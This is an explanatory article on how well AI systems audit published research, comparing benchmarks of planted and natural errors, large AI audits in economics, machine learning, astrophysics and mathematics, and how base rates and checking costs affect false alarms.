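Large conferences have so far adopted AI review that reads papers, but not review that runs their code. According to the Stanford slides, 22,977 papers at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, received an additional AI review, but reviewing numerical experiments by running them has not yet scaled.

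### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Planting errors makes recall easy to measure, but people may plant errors that are easier to find than the ones scientists make by accident.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in ten papers. It also cites a similar test by Chenhao Tan's research group at the University of Chicago, in which the best system found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight subject areas. The benchmark's creator says the most important limitation is that nobody knows how well these results carry over to naturally occurring errors. The errors that AI misses could be the most common or the most damaging.

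A checker's recall can depend heavily on the mix of errors. Suppose a checker finds 99% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones. Its recall would be 93% on a test where 90% of the errors are obvious, but 46% on real papers where 90% are subtle. The benchmark's creator suggests weighting each type of error by how often it occurs in a random sample of papers. For economics and political science, the mass reproduction of 110 papers could supply rough weights, because its teams recorded which kinds of coding error they found.

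SoundnessBench offers the most direct comparison because it tested the same model on both inserted and naturally occurring flaws. Ho and colleagues took 100 proposals that reviewers considered sound and changed them so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but only 1% of the altered versions. It approved about 35% of the naturally weak proposals, or about 27% when the experts' judgements were the standard.

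Some of that gap arises because the researchers deliberately chose drastic changes. Subtler planted flaws might have given results closer to those for natural flaws. Even so, someone who saw only the planted test would have concluded that GPT-5.4 almost never approves a bad design.

The alternative is to use errors that scientists really made. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction. In May 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, with a precision of 6.1%. Every other model scored close to zero. CRED's figure for the first reasoning models, from about the same time, is around 30%. This difference is at most weak evidence that natural errors are harder to find, because the two tests cover different fields and score detections differently. There seem to be no published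 SPOT scores for the models that do well on CRED.

The 6.1% probably understates o3's precision, because SPOT counts a reported error as correct only if it matches one on its list. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* advises readers who doubt the list is complete to look at recall instead. But the paper also reports that models rarely found the same errors again across eight runs, which is a bad sign whether or not the list is complete.

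Natural errors have their own bias, because researchers can only list the ones somebody has already caught. SPOT therefore leaves out unnoticed errors, which are the ones an auditor would be most useful for finding.

Some researchers test checkers on both real and planted mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of errors in published AI papers, measured its checker's precision by having people review 316 suspected mistakes in 60 real papers. It measured recall by planting 90 mistakes in 15 papers and running the checker three times on each. The precision figure therefore shows how often the checker is right when it flags a mistake in an ordinary paper, but the recall figure depends on how realistic the planted mistakes are.

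Many planted errors are also poor tests of what running the code adds, because researchers plant them by changing a sentence or a number in the manuscript, and a good enough reader can find the contradiction. The misspelled city names in the housing study left no contradiction in the manuscript, and the line of code that used them looked reasonable. To plant an error like that, someone would have to think of it and then alter the data. REPRO-Bench avoids the problem by using real errors that human reproducers found, but the agent doesn't have to name them.

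## Audits of the published literature and their false alarms

No one has a complete list of the errors in the published literature, so people have to check what an AI auditor reports. In 2025 and 2026, several teams used AI to audit hundreds or thousands of papers, and they differed widely in how much checking they did.

### Discrepancies in 4,452 economics articles

Schwartz and colleagues ran what is probably the largest audit that redoes the original calculations. It covers articles published since 2000 in five leading economics journals, including *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*. A language model reruns each article's code, compares the output with the published results, and tests how much those results depend on small parts of the data. The audit found discrepancies in the text or appendix of 3,460 articles, 78% of the total.

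The count mixes trivial discrepancies with serious ones. It also combines discrepancies that a person has confirmed with those that only the model has flagged, some of which may be the model's own mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues use the reproduction partly to check whether their workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, so a mismatch may come from an error in either the article or the workflow. They describe the work as ongoing, with the calculations less complete for appendices than for articles, and say the workflow is not meant to evaluate articles.

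The human teams in the mass reproduction found coding errors in just under 24% of papers. If the same rate held here, about 1,050 articles would contain coding errors, less than a third of the number flagged. The other flags would have to be smaller discrepancies, false alarms, or kinds of error the human teams missed.

In the sensitivity tests, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of 1,908 articles. Readers would want to know if a main result depended on one unusual observation, but Schwartz and colleagues refer only to "a reported point estimate", which may not be the main one. An estimate close to zero can also double easily. If a minor wage effect goes from 0.1% to 0.25% when one worker leaves the sample, it has changed by 150% without affecting anybody's conclusions. Such fragility isn't a discrepancy either, because the paper, code and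 data may all agree.

### Flags that people checked

Other teams had people verify a sample of what their systems reported. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues tested AuditOwl on 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent reads the code and looks for evidence for each of the paper's scientific claims. A separate pass then tries to refute the agent's findings, which removes weak accusations.

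AuditOwl retrieved code for 87 of the papers. It reported 609 discrepancies in them, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as high or medium severity. Most were missing code or places where the code did something other than what the paper described. It found the code behind every result it tried to trace for only 8% of papers. Each report points to specific places in the paper and the code, and about half come with a short program that tests the claim.

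*To Err Is Human* used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as a wrong equation or a faulty step in a proof, in 2,500 machine learning papers published between 2018 and 2025. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. According to a Chinese news article about AI audits, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), the checker flagged something in 99.2% of the papers, and 54.0% of the mistakes it reported concerned mathematics or formulas.

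*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers over several months. The AI flagged five, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, from 2023. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a mistake in the proof of a theorem in that paper, in a section whose calculations had worried Castillo-Ramirez for some time.

The table shows how many flags held up, with 95% intervals from the Wilson method.

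| Audit | Who checked | Flags that held up | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditOwl, not incorrect | 11 machine learning researchers | 118 of 120 (98.3%) | 94–99.5% |
| AuditOwl, neither incorrect nor trivial | The same researchers | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 83–94% |
| *To Err Is Human* | Human experts | 263 of 316 (83.2%) | 79–87% |
| Castillo-Ramirez | The mathematician who ran the audit | 5 of 5 (100%) | 57–100% |

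AuditOwl's intervals are probably a little too narrow, because its 120 flags come from only 30 papers and one misunderstanding can produce several bad flags. Still, if the sample is typical, only about ten of the 609 discrepancies are wrong and about 50 more are trivial. The GPT-5 checker raised about 11,750 flags in total, and around 2,000 of them would be wrong.

It isn't clear why AuditOwl did better. Its separate attempt to refute each flag may have helped, and so may access to code. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that a script is missing, but needs expertise and time to judge whether a proof contains a gap.

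### The 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026 Casey Handmer wrote on X that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. According to the post, the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000 of them, and most of the errors had not been corrected.

Durrett (2026) points out in *In defense of astrophysics* that the audit examined only 659 papers in depth, starting with the 200 most cited. The 872 errors come from those papers, an average of 1.3 per paper. The project screened 50,269 papers for superficial signs of trouble, such as retractions, copied text and phrases left behind by a chatbot, and found very little wrong.

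Durrett is a computer scientist who works with astronomers. A colleague, the astrophysicist Paul Torrey, looked at a few of the flags on papers he already knew.

The first error on the list concerns a 2015 paper on the link between a galaxy's mass and its heavy-element content. Astronomers estimate this content from the galaxy's light using conversion formulas called calibrations, and different calibrations give different answers. The paper reports that its simulations match the observed changes in this relationship over cosmic time. Claude objected that the match depends on mixing calibrations for galaxies from different periods.

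Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so it was not an error. The audit's proposed correction was barely readable and relied too heavily on one calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing. Torrey had little reason to protect the paper, having co-written one of the studies that criticise its claim. The disagreement is about how strongly to word a comparison, and it does not belong in a count of "major errors".

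The fourth error concerns a 2018 paper on simulating exploding stars. The paper describes a way to conserve momentum exactly when distributing an explosion's momentum among the surrounding pockets of gas. If one pocket gets a push of 10 to the left, for example, its opposite neighbour gets 10 to the right, and the two cancel. Claude objected that the method then boosts each push separately, so the left might end up with 30 and the right with 40. Durrett disputes this flag too. Handmer doesn't seem to have published a reply to either criticism.

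Two of the 872 flags are too few to show how many are wrong, especially since Torrey chose papers for their familiarity and not at random. Durrett's broader claim that many of the errors are really the AI's therefore needs more evidence, as does the claim that there are 872 errors. Asking astrophysicists to judge a random sample of 120 flags, as Iversen and colleagues did with machine learning researchers, would provide much of that evidence.

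### Two audits of ICML 2026

In the summer of 2026, two large audits examined papers from the ICML machine learning conference. SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago's Chenhao Tan, audited all 168 papers that the conference chose for oral presentations from 23,918 submissions. Its agents read each paper, downloaded the code and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper's claims.

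The press accounts agree on the main results but not on the total number of papers. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI completed reproductions of 105 papers, reproducing more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in only eight. 程 gives the same 34 and eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. With either total, fewer than one in ten papers had more than 80% of their claims reproduced.

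Some of the discrepancies are clearly the papers' fault. One paper's main selling point was that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but the version its authors released trained 6.31%. Another paper has a table based on a grading model that appears nowhere in its code. But SAI's agents also failed to reproduce claims because files were missing or software had become incompatible, and four papers relied on models that are no longer online. 程 notes that a failure to reproduce is very different from fraud.

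SAI's scores also look oddly low beside human reruns of other ICML 2026 papers. SAI's agents confirmed 28–30% of the claims in the median paper, according to 机器之心, while Wang and colleagues' human reruns confirmed 70.3% of results. Differences in the papers and scoring rules may explain some of the gap. Agent error may also explain many of SAI's failures, since agents in Wang and colleagues' tests often failed on results that people had reproduced.

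The other audit was an open competition that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, helped to run. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 35,908 claims from 2,226 papers. They confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 papers. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

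An automated judge made these decisions, according to the organisers' own page, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so either one of them was wrong or they had tested different things. Many participants could afford only small tests. The organisers offered the first 750 people $20 of computing credit each, while 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing an oral paper at about $8,900.

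The competition's organisers withdrew one false claim that a paper's result was incorrect after they found that the running times compared in the reproduction were in different units (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026, *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*).

### Asking the authors

The authors of a paper can often clear up this kind of misunderstanding quickly. Dong and colleagues brought them into the audit at STAI-X 2026, a conference with 36 accepted papers, before the papers were published. The audit covered 133 result items, meaning the 74 figures and 59 tables that reported experiments. It worked as follows:

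1. The authors fill in a checklist. For each figure or table, they name the script that produces it, the expected output, and anything that outsiders can't reproduce.
2. A checking agent spends up to 30 minutes on each item. It records whether the code produced output, what problems arose, and whether the output matches the paper. People compare the figures.
3. A second agent reviews this evidence and decides whether the authors need to explain or repair anything.
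4. Human reviewers approve each request before the authors see it.
5. The authors respond, the agents check again, and the reviewers decide whether to close the issue.

Dong and colleagues write the decision in the third step as

A = q(S, D, B, P)

Here S is the evidence from the checking agent, D is what the authors declared in the checklist, B is the time and computing budget, and P is the conference's policy. The formula can't be calculated, but it separates whether the result has been reproduced (S) from whether the authors need to do anything about it (A). Suppose a package contains data for only one city because the rest are confidential, and the authors said so. The agent can't reproduce the full result, but the authors don't need to do anything.

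The two answers came apart very often in the first round, which used GPT-5.5.

| | Authors need to act | No action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Code produced no output | 17 | 68 |
| Code produced output | 3 | 45 |

If the conference had treated every failed run as a fault in the paper, it would have sent authors 85 complaints, 68 of them (80%) unwarranted in the second agent's judgement. The human reviewers approved 20 issues across ten papers, the same as the number of items on which the agent recommended action. So it seems that the agent did most of the filtering and the reviewers confirmed its decisions.

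All ten author teams updated their code, and two also revised their manuscripts. This suggests that most of the issues were real, though the teams had a strong incentive to cooperate because the conference would not publish papers with unresolved issues. Most of the issues were also about the packages. Fourteen of the 20 involved missing code, nine of them in a single submission, and supplying a missing script doesn't mean the published number was wrong.

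The agents made at least one false accusation. In the second round, an agent reported that a calculation was missing, but a reviewer found the calculation elsewhere in the code and withdrew the complaint.

Dong and colleagues repeated the first round on the same ten papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones, to see what the checklists contributed. The agent requested action in 68 of 117 cases (58.1%) with the authors' answers and 84 (71.8%) without them. Some of the 16 extra requests were probably false alarms that an author's explanation would have prevented, but the experiment had no answer key to confirm this.

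### From a discrepancy to an invalid finding

A discrepancy invalidates a finding only if it is a genuine mistake, affects the analysis behind that finding, and changes the result enough to alter the conclusion. Most discrepancies don't meet all three conditions.

In mathematics, for example, a theorem can be false as written and still be essentially right. Suppose a theorem holds for every positive whole number, but the author wrote "every whole number". Zero is a valid counterexample, but any mathematician would know what the author meant. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger on the blog Proofs and Prompts, sorts the results of an AI search for counterexamples by how serious they are. The counts below are calculated from the post's percentages.

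| Result of the search | Papers before August 2026 | Papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.7%) | 83 (60.6%) |
| Edge case: the intention is clear but the wording has a gap | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 200 (30.5%) | 22 (16.1%) |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.9%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| Total | 656 | 137 |

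The search found a counterexample in 422 (64%) of the older papers, but only 39 of those had a major problem. Reporting the 64% alone would be accurate but would give a badly misleading picture of mathematics.

Some discrepancies do overturn a finding. A 2021 paper by Moretti found that inventors patent more in larger technology clusters. The economist Michael Wiebe, quoted in *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers*, found in a replication that one analysis used the wrong statistical model and another contained a coding error. Correcting both errors made the effects disappear, so larger clusters may not cause more patenting. The *American Economic Review* accepted Wiebe's critique for publication.

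Wiebe also documented eight other issues in an appendix. An auditor that only counted problems would have reported ten, without showing the editor which mattered. Wiebe's case was persuasive because it included the corrected results.

### How base rates affect false alarms

Even an accurate auditor can raise mostly false alarms. The share that are false depends on both the auditor and the base rate, which is the share of papers, tables or single claims that are actually wrong.

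Suppose an auditor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of the sound items. The table shows how this auditor would perform on two sets of 2,000 items.

| | 2% of items are wrong | 25% of items are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong items | 40 | 500 |
| Wrong items that it flags | 36 | 450 |
| Sound items that it flags | 98 | 75 |
| Total flags | 134 | 525 |
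| Flags that are right (precision) | 27% | 86% |

In general,

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. When errors are rare, there are so many sound items that even a small share of them outnumbers the real errors. To get 90% of its flags right with a base rate of 2%, this auditor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, which is 25 times lower.

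The same set of papers can have either base rate, depending on what the auditor is looking for. The mass reproduction found coding errors in about a quarter of its papers, so the results for an auditor that flagged coding errors would be close to those in the right-hand column. Fewer of those papers had an error that overturned the main conclusion. If that share were 2%, almost three-quarters of the papers that an equally accurate auditor flagged for invalid conclusions would be false alarms.

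This may partly explain why AuditOwl's flags held up so well. Gaps between machine learning papers and their code are extremely common, so an agent has plenty to find. Major errors in famous astrophysics papers are presumably much rarer. If each of the 659 papers made 50 checkable claims, a false-alarm rate of just 2.6% would produce about 870 flags even if none of the papers contained a real error. Nobody knows the actual rate, but a large number of flags is weak evidence of real errors by itself.

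The false-alarm rate is also easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. In *ai checks papers for errors*, lennxa relays an estimate that the Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort that uses AI to find errors in papers, is wrong about an error around 10% of the time. This is the share of its flags that are wrong, so its precision is about 90%. The same system would have lower precision on papers with fewer errors.

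### Who pays for the checking

Alleging an error now takes much less work than checking the allegation. The Black Spatula Project spends between 15 cents and a few dollars per paper, according to lennxa. An expert then has to examine each alleged error, and the project's founder, Steve Newman, says finding those experts is its biggest bottleneck. Even at ten minutes each, checking the GPT-5 checker's 11,750 flags would take an expert nearly 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

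lennxa regards false positives as a fairly small problem, since the system only has to do more good than harm overall. That is reasonable if whoever runs the audit also checks the flags before publishing them, as Castillo-Ramirez did. It is less convincing if the auditor publishes everything and leaves the sorting to others. The benefit of a correction spreads across a whole field, but the cost of a false alarm falls on the accused authors and on whoever volunteers to defend them. Durrett complains that the astrophysics audit had people spending their time fixing the AI's errors, when the aim was the reverse.

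Auditors can reduce this burden by providing evidence that is quick to check. A flag with a line number and a short test takes far less effort to judge than a paragraph of criticism. AuditOwl was designed around this idea. However, a test can run without errors and still be wrong, for example if it compares seconds with minutes.

Authors could also run the audit themselves before publication. They know what each variable means and can often dismiss a false alarm in seconds. According to Proofs and Prompts, many mathematicians now check their drafts with AI before posting them. This may be why the search found fewer counterexamples in the papers from August and September, although those papers could also differ in other ways. Authors have less incentive to look for problems that would invalidate their own results, so an independent check would still be useful.

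### Errors that nobody flagged

Checking an auditor's flags on real papers measures its precision but not its recall, because an article with no flags may be sound or may contain errors the auditor missed. Measuring recall requires a test with known errors, such as CRED.

The GPT-5 checker could be missing a large share of real mistakes. 程 reports that it misses about four in ten planted mistakes per run. If it misses natural mistakes at the same rate, it would miss about 2.6 per paper, in addition to the roughly 3.9 real ones among its 4.7 flags.

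Some papers also never get a full audit. AuditOwl found no code to examine for 13 of its 100 papers. At STAI-X, limits on time and computing power prevented full reproduction of 68 of the 133 items. Papers with no usable package may well contain more errors than the others, but they produce the fewest flags of this kind.

The measures that prevent false alarms can also hide real errors. In one of Dong and colleagues' papers, the authors' checklist explained how to assemble a table from saved results. All three agents with the checklist followed those instructions and so missed that the code that generated the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper. One agent with a blank checklist found the discrepancy by tracing the numbers further back.

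Repeating an audit with the same agent gives some idea of how much it overlooks. With completed checklists, Dong and colleagues' agent recommended action on 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 items in its three runs, so at least some of its decisions changed between runs.

Comparing two different auditors is more informative. Suppose one finds 20 real errors and the other finds 25, with ten in common. The first found ten of the second's 25, which suggests a recall of 40% and a total of about 50 errors, 15 of which neither found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The calculation assumes that the two auditors miss errors independently. If both overlook the same subtle mistakes, as models with similar training might, they will overlap more on the easy ones, and the estimate of missed errors will be too low.
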